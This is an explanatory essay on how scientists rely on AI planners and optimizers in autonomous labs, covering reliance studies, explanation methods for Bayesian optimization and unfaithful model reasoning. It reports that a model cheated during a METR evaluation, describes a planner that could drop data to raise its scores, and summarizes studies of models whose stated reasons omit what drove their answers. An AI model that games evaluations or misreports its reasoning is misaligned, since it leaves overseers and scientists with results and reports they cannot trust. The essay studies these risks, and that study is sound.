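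The result is limited because the "human" was a model that answered instantly and consistently, the researchers had decided in advance that region A was the right answer, and a film's faults happen to show in a photograph. A bad droplet in PoLARIS or a badly mixed powder might look fine. Tiihonen and colleagues also warn that an inspector's opinions steer the search, so a mistaken inspector could keep it away from a good region.

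### Drift, contamination and mix-ups

Physical errors can enter the record as ordinary data. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026), a preprint not yet peer reviewed, lists silent failures, drift over time, contamination and sample mix-ups among the problems that can invalidate a sound plan in biology. Robots that don't check their own work add to the risk. Most robot handling in self-driving laboratories has no real-time error detection, according to the abstract of Chemspeed's *Localization, inspection, and reasoning (LIRA) module for autonomous workflows in self-driving laboratories* (2026). That paper presents a camera system meant to fix this, so it may make the problem look more widespread than it is. Still, an error rate like the A-Lab's 3.9% counts only faults that stopped a task, which leaves out cases where a robot delivers the wrong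 vial without interruption.

In the earlier single-trial example, a yield of 72% at 80 °C led the surrogate to forecast 69.4% at 90 °C. Suppose the 72% came from another vial because of a mix-up, and the true yield at 80 °C was 50%. With the right number, the surrogate would have forecast 50% at 90 °C, almost 20 points lower, with the same standard deviation of 9.4. Later trials nearby would correct the forecast if the system ran them. But a mix-up that made a good recipe look bad would steer the search away from the conditions where more trials could reveal the mistake.

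Drift is a worse problem in an adaptive campaign than in a randomized experiment such as one of Fisher's field trials. If a detector's reading creeps up by 0.1% per trial, the last reading in a campaign of 120 trials will be about 12% too high compared with the first. In a fixed plan, the experimenter can run the treatments in random order to spread this error across all of them. An optimizer can't shuffle its trials, because it uses earlier results to choose later ones. It also tends to test the recipes it rates highest late in the campaign, so upward drift inflates their results and the campaign appears to be improving. Downward drift may lead the software to abandon a region that was getting better. Residue carried over from one sample to the next can have a similar effect, since each result then depends partly on the previous recipe.

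### Raising the score without reaching the goal

The films in region B scored well but were not stable. The optimizer had no information about what its users wanted beyond the score, and it reached these films by accident. A language-model planner has more ways to score well without meeting the goal, because it may write the analysis code as well as choose the experiments.

In an invented example, four copies of one mixture yield 2.1, 2.3, 2.4 and 3.2 grams per liter, an average of 2.5. If the planner's code drops the lowest value as an outlier, the average rises to 2.63. The recipe now looks 5% better, though the chemistry hasn't changed. A scientist might do the same for a good reason, such as a bubble in that well, so a reader who sees only the final average can't tell whether the exclusion was justified.

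In June 2026 METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated during its evaluation. METR did not treat the resulting figures as robust. It was looking for cheating and has long experience with such tests, whereas a laboratory that installs a planner to tune reactions may have neither advantage. However, an instrument is much harder to tamper with than a scoring program. The risk is probably greatest in program search, where both the candidate and its evaluator are software, and in laboratories that let the planner control the analysis.

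Work can be competent throughout and still not support its conclusion. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents did all of the engineering, but the papers' original authors judged the agents' results and rejected both. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

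Two projects are far too few to estimate how often this happens. The people who rejected them had already worked on the same questions, which may have made them hard on rival answers but also left them unusually well prepared to judge. Most people who receive a finished project from an AI agent haven't done that work. They can see that the code runs and that the experiments finished, but this was also true of both rejected projects.

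## Do professionals rely on such systems too much or too little?

The researchers who rejected the AI agents' projects could compare the agents' results with their own views. Studies of reliance set up this comparison by recording a person's judgment, showing her a machine's advice, letting her change her mind, and checking both answers against the truth.

### Counting switches and refusals

Max Schemmer and colleagues used this procedure to define two rates in *Appropriate reliance on AI advice* (2023). The rate of correct switches is how often people changed to the advice when they were wrong and it was right. The rate of correct refusals is how often they kept their own answer when they were right and the advice was wrong.

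Suppose a chemist compares many pairs of catalysts. For each pair, she predicts which will give the higher yield, sees the software's prediction, and then gives a final answer. Another laboratory has already tested every pair, so we know the right answers. She and the software disagree about 50 pairs. The software is right about 30 of these, and she switches to its answer for 24 of them (80%). She is right about the other 20, but she keeps her answer for only 8 (40%).

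| How she treats the advice | Correct switches, out of 30 | Correct refusals, out of 20 | Right answers, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Always follows it | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| As in the example | 24 | 8 | 32 |
| Switches only when she should | 30 | 20 | 50 |

The chemist over-relies on the software, because she accepts 60% of its wrong advice and rejects only 20% of its right advice. But she still does better than she would by always ignoring it or always following it. Telling her to be more skeptical could make her decisions worse. If a warning made her 20 percentage points less likely to accept any advice, right or wrong, she would make 18 correct switches and 12 correct refusals, and her total would fall from 32 to 30. She needs a better way to tell right advice from wrong.

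These rates don't fit experimentation well, because calculating them requires knowing the right answer. If a chemist drops her own recipe and runs the system's, nobody runs hers, so nobody learns whether her first judgment was right. The rates can mislead even when the result is known. If she accepts a good bet that usually fails, like candidate B in the earlier example, and it yields 60%, she is counted as having followed bad advice, although her decision was sound.

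The advice may also not be a single answer, since a surrogate model gives a range and many systems suggest several trials at once. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, describes a 2026 framework by Mishra and Schoeffer for measuring reliance on such advice, including intervals. The framework is closer to what a chemist sees, but someone still has to know the true value to score her reliance.

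Replaying recorded experiments could partly show whether chemists rely on such systems too much or too little. The reaction datasets that MacKnight, Regio and colleagues used have a recorded result for every combination, so researchers could ask chemists to choose a trial before and after seeing a suggestion and then score the whole campaign. This would credit exploration, because a failed trial that led to a better recipe later would count in the chemist's favor. Studies of laboratory users have mostly measured attitudes instead.

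### What laboratory users say

*Autonomous laboratories for accelerated materials discovery* (Hung, Yager and colleagues, 2024) describes a survey of materials researchers that the Toyota Research Institute ran in spring 2023, which got 102 responses. One question asked experimentalists which tasks they would not want to automate. Of the 54 people who answered, only 26% (about 14) were comfortable automating their full workflow. The others wanted people to keep tasks such as forming hypotheses, designing experiments and interpreting data. They were much more willing to hand over slow work, and 64% wanted to automate the step that limited the speed of their research.

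In a survey by Hung and colleagues, people who called themselves experts in laboratory automation had no concerns about trusting it. Non-experts did, and they also thought it important to have a non-automated way to validate automated work. The experts may have learned from experience that the machines were reliable, or people who trust machines may be more likely to become experts in them. Experts may also have stopped looking for errors that cause no alarm. The survey can't distinguish these explanations, and Hung and colleagues warn that recruiting people by email and social media may have biased the results.

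Interviews show the same caution in more detail. *Researchers' perceptions of automating scientific research* (Douglas, 2025) analyzes 16 interviews with researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. Several interviewees were reluctant to automate data analysis. One worried about bias and accuracy in the algorithms, and another said that a robot might miss "quite minute but incredibly important details". The interviews ended in May 2023, before the A-Lab paper came out, so hindsight did not shape their doubts about the kind of step that went wrong there.

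One of Douglas's interviewees, who builds software that recommends conservation measures, said that environmental managers often don't use the results and just "take the vibe". The interviewee explained that managers dislike losing their say and have competing objectives that the model leaves out. If so, some of what looks like under-reliance is a reasonable response to a model that optimizes the wrong thing.

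Other studies examine trust or workload. *Ethics of Autonomous Experimental Systems*, based on interviews with scientists in the New York area, lists human validation and the trust of peers among the factors that affect decisions to automate. A chemist might therefore avoid a system she trusts if she expects reviewers to doubt its materials. *Beyond the Desk* (2026) interviewed 12 scientists about the use of AI in laboratories and field work. *ORGANA* (2024) reports a user study in which a robotic chemistry assistant reduced physical load and frustration. The study also identified thorough reports, and alerts when the robot was uncertain, as ways to increase trust. It shows that chemists found the robot useful, but it doesn't show whether they would have noticed if the robot had been wrong.

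Stated trust is also a poor guide to behavior. *Scientists might be reaffirming the relevance of human oversight* (Leonel da Silva, Du and Eyal, 2026) cites a survey by the publisher Wiley in which the share of researchers using AI rose from 45% in 2024 to 62% in 2025, while the share worried about hallucinations (plausible but false statements) rose from 51% to 64%. The survey also found less trust among more experienced users, the opposite of the pattern among Toyota's automation experts. The two surveys may be about different things, since a researcher can have good reason to trust a pipetting robot and distrust a chatbot.

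These surveys and interviews are weak evidence of how professionals behave. The samples are small, the participants were mostly self-selected, and much of the data comes from 2022 and 2023, before language-model planners ran large campaigns. None of the studies measured how often laboratory users accepted a wrong result or rejected a good suggestion.

### Engineers given a machine's advice

The closest study comes from engineering design. Nandy, Herrera and Goucher-Lambert (2025), in *Adopting “blackbox” engineering advice*, asked 90 people, mostly engineering students, to choose the better of two brackets for lifting a jet engine. In one experiment, participants balanced weight against how far the bracket bent under load. Another experiment added manufacturing time. Participants could rotate a 3D model of each bracket, look at graphs of its performance, and see which one a "model" recommended.

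The researchers scripted the recommendations. Each participant made 30 choices, and the reported percentages imply that 15 suggestions were correct, 6 were incorrect and 9 were arbitrary because the two brackets were about equally good. Excluding the arbitrary cases, the model was right 71% of the time, so an engineer who always knew the better bracket would have agreed with it that often. The median participant agreed 57% of the time when there were two objectives and 62% when there were three.

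In the two-objective experiment, participants avoided the worse bracket in 83% of cases where the model recommended it and chose the better bracket in 73% of cases where the model recommended that one, so they were more likely to reject good advice than to follow bad advice. With three objectives, neither error was clearly more common.

Participants responded differently to the arbitrary suggestions. In the first experiment, which had two objectives, they followed them 78% of the time, although the brackets were equally good and the model had in effect chosen at random. In the second, which had three, they followed them 45% of the time or slightly less, about what chance would give. Nandy and colleagues suggest that people in the first experiment had too little information to decide and used the suggestion to break the tie. Some participants in the second had a clear order of priorities,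 which gave them another way to decide.

So the same people relied too little on the machine when it could calculate the answer and too much when it couldn't. Relying too much matters in a campaign, where many candidates are nearly tied. Following an arbitrary suggestion does no harm when the options are equal, but the user may think there was a reason for it.

The participants' trust was better calibrated than their behavior. When they were asked afterwards how often the model had been right, the median answer was 70% in the two-objective experiment and 60% or 70% in the three-objective one, depending on the group. They seem to have known roughly how good the advice was, but not which advice to follow.

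There are reasons to be careful with the finding of under-reliance. Nandy and colleagues didn't record participants' choices before they saw the advice, so nobody can calculate Schemmer's two rates or say how many people would have picked the right bracket anyway. The model also gave every objective equal weight, while some participants put strength first because the part would fly on an aircraft. The scoring counts this as an error, but a practicing engineer might call it good judgment. The result may also be specific to a machine that was right 71% of the time. In earlier work that the paper cites, engineering designers' confidence in an AI stayed stable when it was 80% accurate and fell quickly when it was 20% accurate.

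### Visible errors and confident mistakes

Psychologists have found both too little and too much reliance on machines in other tasks. Algorithm aversion is a reluctance to use an algorithm, even one that does better than people. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named it in 2015, after experiments in which people were less likely to choose an algorithm over a human forecaster if they had watched it make forecasts, including mistakes, even when they had seen it beat the human. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's wrong advice when a person could have caught the error.

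Neither over-reliance nor under-reliance is universal. Jennifer Logg and colleagues reported in 2019 that people often prefer advice from an algorithm to advice from a person. This preference was weaker when the alternative was their own judgment or when they had expertise. In the forecasting experiments, experts were less accurate than non-experts because they discounted the algorithm's advice. This is worrying for laboratories, whose users are experts, although a chemist working on a familiar reaction may have more reason to trust their own judgment than an expert forecasting world events.

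Algorithm aversion could easily affect Bayesian optimization, because its deliberate exploration produces visible failures. A chemist who runs five suggestions like B and gets five disappointing yields has learned little about the system, even though it appears to have failed five times. Her aversion may also persist, because she never sees how the suggestions she refuses would have turned out. If she instead trusts the system too much and runs a bad suggestion, the measurement usually shows that the trial was bad.

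A wrong conclusion at the end of a campaign may get no such correction, and the machine's stated confidence could do more harm there. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues tested the effect of stated confidence in *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (2026), using 184 members of the public and 20 hard logic puzzles. Participants answered each puzzle alone, then saw a suggested answer labeled with high, medium or low confidence, and could change their own. The "AI" was again a script, and its suggestions were right for 10 of the 20 puzzles.

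The confidence was well calibrated in 8 puzzles, meaning high for a correct answer or low for an incorrect one. It was reversed in 7 and medium in the other 5. Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the well-calibrated puzzles and by 2 points on the miscalibrated ones, a gain too small to distinguish from zero.

Fregosi and colleagues then measured each bias as a ratio. For automation bias, they divided how often people gave up a correct initial answer for wrong advice by how often they kept it. The ratio was 0.14 for well-calibrated advice and 0.46 for miscalibrated advice, so people mostly kept their correct answers in both cases but gave them up more often when the wrong advice came with high confidence. For the opposite error, which they call conservatism bias, they divided how often people who started out wrong rejected correct advice by how often they accepted it. This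 ratio rose from 0.54 for well-calibrated advice to 6.29 for miscalibrated advice, so people rejected correct advice much more often than they accepted it when it came with low confidence.

People were thus using the labels even though the labels were nearly useless. The label pointed the right way in only 8 of the 15 puzzles that had a high or low label. Participants couldn't have known this, since nobody told them about the calibration and they saw the reversed labels mixed in with the good ones. They also rated high-confidence advice as more useful than low-confidence advice (2.48 against 1.87 on a four-point scale), while well-calibrated advice scored only slightly above miscalibrated advice (2.21 against 2.09).

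This experiment tested an extreme kind of miscalibration, in which the labels were confident about exactly the wrong answers. A user can correct for a surrogate that is overconfident everywhere by widening all its ranges, but that doesn't fix labels like these. The well-calibrated and miscalibrated cases also used different puzzles in a fixed order, so some of the difference may come from the puzzles. Still, the result is evidence that people need accurate odds when deciding whether to believe a claim, even if an optimizer can search well without them.

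### Are people and machines better together?

If people knew when to rely on a machine, a person and a machine together would do at least as well as the better of the two. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone of MIT checked this in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments with 370 comparisons. On average, the combinations beat people working alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23.

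The result depended on whether the person or the machine was better alone. When people were better, adding the machine improved their results by 0.46 standard deviations. When the machine was better, adding a person made its results worse by 0.54 standard deviations. In tasks where people made decisions, combinations did worse on average than the better of the two alone. They did better on average in tasks where people created something, but only about a tenth of the comparisons covered such tasks, and the gain could have been due to chance.

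The later experiments fit this pattern fairly well. In the pilot for the puzzle study, people working alone got about 26% right. Even if the advice had raised accuracy by 20 points on every puzzle, participants who started at that level would have reached 46%, less than the 50% they could have got by copying every answer. So they under-relied on the advice overall, despite the automation bias. In the bracket study, the median participant chose the better design about 76% of the time, compared with 71% for the model alone. Nobody tested the engineers without advice, so we don't know whether it helped them.

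The meta-analysis is difficult to apply to laboratories mainly because of how people and machines shared the work. In more than 95% of the systems it covers, a person made the final decision after seeing the machine's output. In Lam Research's etching game, the best results came when an engineer chose the early recipes and an algorithm chose all the later ones. The poor average for people who review every suggestion is therefore weak evidence about people who hand over part of a campaign.

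Other features of laboratory work could increase or decrease reliance. Laboratory users know the subject and may work with one system for months, so they have a better chance to learn how it behaves than someone who uses it for 20 puzzles. They also lose something when a run is wasted. But a chemist may never find out that a better recipe existed, whereas a puzzle has one right answer that the experimenters know.

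Results don't always transfer even between studies of advice. Nandy and colleagues cite a study in which people who lost confidence in themselves began to rely on poor AI suggestions, and a similar study on an engineering task that found the opposite relationship. They also cite evidence that design teams often stop exploring on their own once they follow an AI's advice. If the same thing happens in laboratories, a team could have good reasons to accept each suggestion and still lose the independent ideas that might have led it to a better region to explore.

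The evidence doesn't show that professionals generally rely on these systems too much or too little. A reasonable guess is that they rely too little on proposed experiments, whose failures they can see, and too much on finished analyses, whose errors they can't see. The bracket study and the A-Lab each fit half of this guess, but nobody has tested both halves on the same users.

### Losing the skill that catches errors

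Relying on a system can also change the person who uses it. The best-known recent evidence is a 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. It looked at colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to look for growths in the bowel, at four centers in Poland that had introduced AI to highlight suspected growths on the screen. The researchers compared colonoscopies that doctors did without the AI in the three months before its introduction with ones they did without it in the three months after.

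Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards they found one in 145 of 648 (22.4%), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so the drop cannot be explained by beginners failing to learn.

The study did not assign patients or periods at random, so it doesn't prove that the AI caused the drop. The number of colonoscopies also rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI arrived, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. Even with the AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is below the earlier rate without it. If lost skill were the whole explanation, we might expect the AI to make up for it, so a change in workload or in the patients probably explains part of the drop. The study also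 can't show whether the doctors would have recovered after a few weeks without the AI.

The colonoscopy doctors were using one visual skill many times a week, while a chemist who stops mixing powders may still read diffraction patterns every day. She might therefore lose skill more slowly than they did, or only in the tasks she no longer does. But the doctors had already learned their skill, and a student who joins a self-driving laboratory may never learn the skills it automates.

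Leonel da Silva and colleagues worry that young researchers won't learn how a pipette "feels" when something is wrong, or when to question an automated result, although their paper is an argument with no new data. They build on Lisanne Bainbridge's argument in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation leaves people to handle the rare, difficult failures while taking away the practice they need to handle them. A person with little bench experience can still respond to an alert about a jammed rack, but recognizing that the A-Lab had misidentified powders required chemists who could read the diffraction patterns themselves.

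Loss of skill would also make reliance harder to judge. As a chemist's own predictions get worse, she will less often be right when the machine is wrong, and following it more often may be her best policy. She could look well calibrated by Schemmer's measure, with a high rate of correct switches and few chances to refuse correctly, even though the laboratory had lost the person who would have noticed the machine's mistakes.

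## Do explanations help people rely on the right suggestions?

The chemist in the earlier example accepted 80% of the software's right advice, but also 60% of its wrong advice. Some developers hope that explaining each suggestion will help users tell the two apart. A higher score wouldn't prove that it had, because explanations might simply make her more likely to accept any advice. If they raised both acceptance rates by 10 percentage points, she would make 27 correct switches instead of 24 and 6 correct refusals instead of 8. Her total would rise from 32 to 33, although she judged the advice no better than before.

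### What an explanation describes

Some explanations are rules that give ranges for the parameters. *Explanation Format Does Not Matter; But Explanations Do* (Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues, 2025) describes TNTRules, which draws many recipes at random and gets the surrogate model's prediction and standard deviation for each. It groups similar recipes with similar predictions and turns each group into a rule. An invented example is "if the temperature is 75 to 95 °C and the concentration is 0.2 to 0.4 molar, the yield will be 54% to 82%". The range for the yield is the predicted mean plus or minus two standard deviations. TNTRules then ranks the rules, for instance by how much of the search space they cover, and drops the lowest-ranked. A shorter version for people tuning a process lists which parameters to adjust, within what ranges, and which to leave alone.

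Another kind divides the credit for a suggestion among the parameters. It uses Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to split a payoff fairly among players who earned it together. In ShapleyBO, the method that Rodemann, Croppi and colleagues (2024) present in *Explaining Bayesian Optimization by Shapley Values Facilitates Human-AI Collaboration*, the players are the parameters and the payoff is the recipe's acquisition score. The credit for parameter j is

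φⱼ = Σ [|S|! (p − 1 − |S|)! / p!] × [v(S ∪ j) − v(S)]

where p is the number of parameters and the sum runs over every group S that leaves out j. The term v(S) is the average score when the parameters in S have their suggested values and the others vary. In words, the method adds the parameter to every possible group of the others, notes how much the score changes, and takes a weighted average.

This example uses candidate B again and assumes that a recipe has only two parameters. The score is the upper confidence bound, here the prediction plus one standard deviation. All the averages in the table are invented except in the last row.

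| Parameters set to B's values | Predicted yield | Standard deviation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 56 | 6 | 62 |
| Temperature only | 65 | 6 | 71 |
| Concentration only | 57 | 9 | 66 |
| Both | 68 | 10 | 78 |

Setting the temperature raises the score by 9 if the concentration still varies and by 12 if it is already set, so the temperature gets the average, 10.5. The concentration gets the average of 4 and 7, or 5.5. Together they account for the full 16-point difference in score between an average recipe and B.

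The same sum works separately on the two middle columns. The temperature's 10.5 points consist of 10 from the prediction and 0.5 from the uncertainty, while the concentration's 5.5 consist of 2 and 3.5. So the system chose B's temperature because the predicted yields there are good, and B's concentration mostly because predictions in that range are uncertain. This could help a chemist see which part of the recipe is exploration. The split works only for acquisition functions that are sums, which rules out expected improvement. The credits also compare B with an average recipe, and she may care more about why B scored 78 when candidate A scored 76, which requires A's credits too.

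*Looping in the Human* (Adachi, Planden and colleagues, 2023) describes CoExBO, which shows the expert two candidates side by side in every round. One has the highest upper confidence bound. The other also reflects the expert's preferences, which the software learns from her choices between pairs of candidates. The display maps the surrogate model's predictions and the estimated preferences over the two most important parameters, and shows Shapley values for both candidates. Once the result is in, the expert sees the probability that she picked the better candidate. This probability is calculated from the updated surrogate because the other candidate isn't run, so a good choice can look like a mistake if the surrogate is wrong.

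Lastly, a language model can comment on the search in ordinary prose. *Language-Based Bayesian Optimization Research Assistant (BORA)* (Cissé, Evangelopoulos and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which an ordinary optimizer runs much of the search and a language model steps in when progress stalls. The language model comments on the results so far and lists hypotheses, each with a reason, a confidence level and a recipe to test it. Depending on how uncertain the surrogate model is, the language model either proposes recipes itself or picks two of the optimizer's five best candidates.

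Rules, credits and maps describe the surrogate model, so they can be accurate even when the model's predictions about the chemistry are wrong. In the earlier example of the wrong vial, an explanation would correctly credit the temperature for a forecast that was almost 20 points too high. In the perovskite campaign, an explanation could have accurately described why the optimizer favored films that scored well but were not stable. Users can still catch such an error if the explanation conflicts with something they know, for instance if it gives most of the credit to an ingredient they are sure is inert.

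### Cooking eggs with an optimizer

Chakraborty and colleagues identified only one earlier method of explaining Bayesian optimization, CoExBO, that had been tested with people at all. They recruited 225 adults online, excluded 12 who failed an attention check, and analyzed results from the other 213, most of whom cooked often. Participants used a virtual egg-cooking machine with six sliders, which set the egg's mass, thermal properties, yolk-to-white ratio and starting temperature, the temperature at the edge of the yolk, and the altitude. A formula turned these values into a cooking time, and an egg counted as perfect if the time fell between 4 minutes 20 seconds and 4 minutes 45 seconds.

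The sliders started at the optimizer's recommended values, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. One or two sliders were locked. Participants had five tries at each egg and learned after each try whether the egg was undercooked, overcooked, nearly right or perfect. After a practice egg, everyone cooked three eggs with only the recommended values, and then three different eggs with an explanation as well. A third of the participants saw the explanation as a bar chart, a third as a list of rules, and a third as a short text. All three formats presented the output of TNTRules. GPT-4 wrote the texts, and the researchers checked them for errors.

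| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect eggs, out of 639 | 185 (29%) | 344 (54%) |
| "I was able to understand the AI recommendations" (1 to 5) | 3.38 | 3.92 |
| Trust questionnaire, total score | 58.6 | 61.2 |
| Mental demand (higher is worse) | 64.8 | 58.6 |

(The paper also gives average success rates of 32% and 59%. These don't match the counts, since everyone cooked the same number of eggs, but the improvement is about the same either way.)

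Participants always cooked the eggs without explanations first, so by the time they saw an explanation they had cooked four eggs, with up to 20 chances to learn how the sliders worked. Chakraborty and colleagues varied the eggs so that nobody could reuse old settings, but participants could still have learned that a small change in yolk temperature matters more than a small change in mass. The study had no group that cooked all six eggs without explanations, which would have shown how much practice helps. Practice probably doesn't account for the whole gain, because the gain is large for so few eggs.

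A better reason for the gain is that the explanations contained extra advice. For the ostrich egg, the text told participants to leave the thermal properties alone and to set the yolk-to-white ratio between 0.6 and 0.7, the egg's temperature between 32 and 34 °C and the yolk temperature between 61 and 62 °C. The sliders ran from 0.4 to 1, 0 to 35 °C and 60 to 90 °C, so the advice ruled out all but about one in 3,000 of the possible combinations of those three settings. All three recommended values were wrong, and two lay outside the advised ranges, so participants could also tell that those two needed changing. They would probably have done just as well if the researchers had called the ranges a correction instead of an explanation. The study shows that good tuning advice helps people tune, but it can't separate that effect from any benefit of understanding the suggestion.

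The three formats didn't differ significantly in success, number of tries, trust or workload. This evidence is weaker than the paper's title implies, because with 71 people per format and success rates that varied widely from person to person, the study could easily have missed a real difference of 10 percentage points between two formats.

Trust rose by 2.6 points, about a quarter of the standard deviation among participants. Some of the increase may reflect their better results, since people who cook more perfect eggs have reason to trust the system more. Participants also felt they understood the recommendations better, although their scores on the trust questionnaire's scale for understanding and predictability didn't improve.

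Explanations can increase trust without helping people tell good suggestions from bad ones. Chakraborty and colleagues found no evidence of over-reliance, and report that among successful results about 56% of participants stayed within the advised ranges throughout. But every explanation was truthful, so the study couldn't test whether people would follow a misleading one. They acknowledge that the accuracy of the explanations may have raised trust, and that participants probably had no expectations about which parameters mattered. Chemists usually do have such expectations, which could help them spot a bad explanation or lead them to reject a good one. Repeating the study with a third of the advised ranges excluding every good setting would show whether people can tell good explanations from bad ones.

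### Tests with four experts and a simulated one

Adachi and colleagues tested CoExBO on four battery researchers, whose task was to find the mixture of solvents and lithium salt that conducts ions best. The test covered two families of mixtures, one that the researchers knew well and one that none of them had worked with. The measurements were simulated using an equation fitted to published data, with random noise added.

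With explanations, the experts picked the better of the two candidates more often and found good mixtures faster. Their accuracy also stayed steady over the campaign, whereas without explanations it fluctuated, especially in the later rounds. CoExBO gives the expert's preferences less weight as the campaign continues, and with the setting in the paper, the surrogate outweighs them from about the tenth round. The two candidates then become more similar, so the better one is harder to identify but the choice also matters less.

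This fading influence is meant to protect against bad judgment. Adachi and colleagues prove that even an expert who is always wrong does no harm in the long run, but they note that the search may do worse than the ordinary method in the short term. A laboratory with only a dozen runs would finish its whole campaign within that short term.

The experts' behavior varied more than the averages suggest. One relied heavily on the optimizer's suggestions at first, which Adachi and colleagues call automation bias, and another kept trusting their own preferences even as the surrogate improved. Adachi and colleagues credit CoExBO with reducing such biases by explaining its choices and giving users feedback on their accuracy, but four people are too few to show this, and the feedback alone could have had this effect. The researchers also noticed that the experts tended to expect an "oracle" that understood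 the whole scientific process. If users treat Shapley values as coming from such an oracle, explanations could increase over-reliance, because users could mistake the values for findings about electrolytes when they describe a model fitted to a few dozen points.

Rodemann and colleagues tested a "human" partner in simulation, with no people making decisions. They simulated the preferences of 15 volunteers using data from the volunteers' earlier comparisons of settings on an exosuit, a soft wearable device that supports the back during lifting. The partner was a second optimizer, which had 90 data points while the main optimizer started with 3. It overruled a suggestion when the suggestion's Shapley values differed too much from its own. This team beat the optimizer alone, the partner alone and two other teams for all 15 volunteers, significantly so for 10. But when the partner had much less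 starting data, every team did worse than the optimizer alone. So Shapley values can help people decide when to overrule a system if they already know more than it does and read the values as consistently as software does.

### Explanations and wrong advice

Researchers studying other kinds of AI advice have tested what the egg study left out. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021), people judged the sentiment of reviews and answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The AI's help improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. The opening example shows the same pattern, which is the main reason to doubt that the egg study's result would hold if the advice were misleading.

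Later work suggests that whether explanations help depends on how easily people can check them. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) had people solve mazes with a simulated AI's help, and found that over-reliance depended on how hard the task and the explanation were. Highlighting a path through a hard maze, for example, lets a person confirm the answer much faster than she could find it. Most explanations of Bayesian optimization don't allow such a check. A chemist who reads that the best yields lie between 80 and 90 °C can confirm it only by running the reaction, which she would have had to do anyway.

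Experiments with language models in 2025 had similar results. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, reports a preregistered experiment with 308 people in which explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Mark Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers even when the answers were no more accurate. In the puzzle experiment by Fregosi and colleagues, even a "high confidence" label had a similar effect.

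Most of these participants weren't experts, and their questions had known answers. A chemist choosing her next trial might be more careful, or might respond to a fluent explanation as they did. Nobody seems to have tested this by showing laboratory scientists both good and bad suggestions from an optimizer, with and without explanations. Until someone does, the most useful explanations are probably those that a user can check before the run, such as a planner's reason with a reference to the supporting paper.

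### Does a language model choose for the reasons it gives?

Shapley values are calculated from the same score that picked the recipe, so they reflect how the system chose, apart from any approximation in the calculation, whereas a language model's commentary has no such link to the choice. Cissé and colleagues measured how well BORA searches and found that it beat the other methods on most of their tests. They didn't test whether the commentary helps its readers or whether the stated reasons match the choices. They warn that the language model's reasoning can differ considerably between runs with identical prompts. If the same results lead to different recipes on two occasions, the choice depended partly on chance, and a reader wouldn't learn this from either rationale.

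Other experiments show that models can give reasons that leave out what influenced their answers. Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023) began multiple-choice prompts with worked examples whose options were reordered so that the right answer was always "A". The models then chose "A" more often on new questions and wrote plausible arguments for it without mentioning the pattern. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned it about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's 39%. Newer models may do better, and neither experiment involved a laboratory planner, but a planner's results can also contain misleading patterns, such as a reagent that was used only on days when the detector read high.

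BORA's language model systematically started at special points, such as the edges, the center or all zeros, on artificial test functions that the researchers had renamed so that it wouldn't recognize them. Such points are good guesses for functions written by mathematicians, and on one function the model nearly always found the optimum in the first few trials. But there is no reason to expect the optimum in a chemistry experiment to be at a round number. A user could discover this habit by looking at where the model starts over many campaigns, but might never learn of it from the model's commentary.

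A chemist can also test a planner's stated reason by changing the fact it depends on. If the planner recommends a bulkier phosphine to suppress a side reaction, she can remove the side product from the results it is given and ask again several times, since its answers vary. If it keeps recommending the bulkier phosphine, the side reaction probably wasn't the reason.

The planner's stated reason may be chemically sound even if it had nothing to do with the choice. If bulkier phosphines do suppress the side reaction, the chemist has grounds to run the recipe, however the planner arrived at it. But she can't use the stated reason to predict what the planner will recommend next, or assume, for example, that it will stop recommending bulky phosphines once the side reaction is gone.

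BORA decides how much to rely on its language model from the results of the model's past suggestions, not from its reasons or stated confidence. Each intervention scores 1 if it beats the best result so far and at most 0.5 if it doesn't, with lower scores for larger shortfalls. If the best yield is 72% and the model's best suggestion gives 60%, the score is 0.46. BORA averages the last three scores and consults the model sooner when the average rises. This is a crude measure, since three results are very few and a well-chosen exploratory trial scores lower if it fails. A user who keeps a longer record, with the stated confidence beside each result, could check whether her planner's "high confidence" suggestions do better than the others.

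## Who should decide each step, and who answers for the result?

An optimizer can treat a human expert much as BORA treats its language model, consulting her less when her suggestions give poor results. A chemist has knowledge that the surrogate model lacks, but she is sometimes wrong, and how often can't be known in advance. In the etching game, "human first, computer last" dealt with this by passing all the choices from the expert to the algorithm at a single point. In other methods, both influence the choices throughout a campaign, though the simplest of these needs the expert's input only at the start.

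### A belief that fades

Before the campaign, the chemist marks where she thinks the best recipe lies. The software turns her answer into a number π for each recipe, which is higher where she thinks the best one is more likely to be. In πBO, a method that Carl Hvarfner and colleagues published in 2022, the optimizer then ranks recipes by

acquisition score × π^(β/n)

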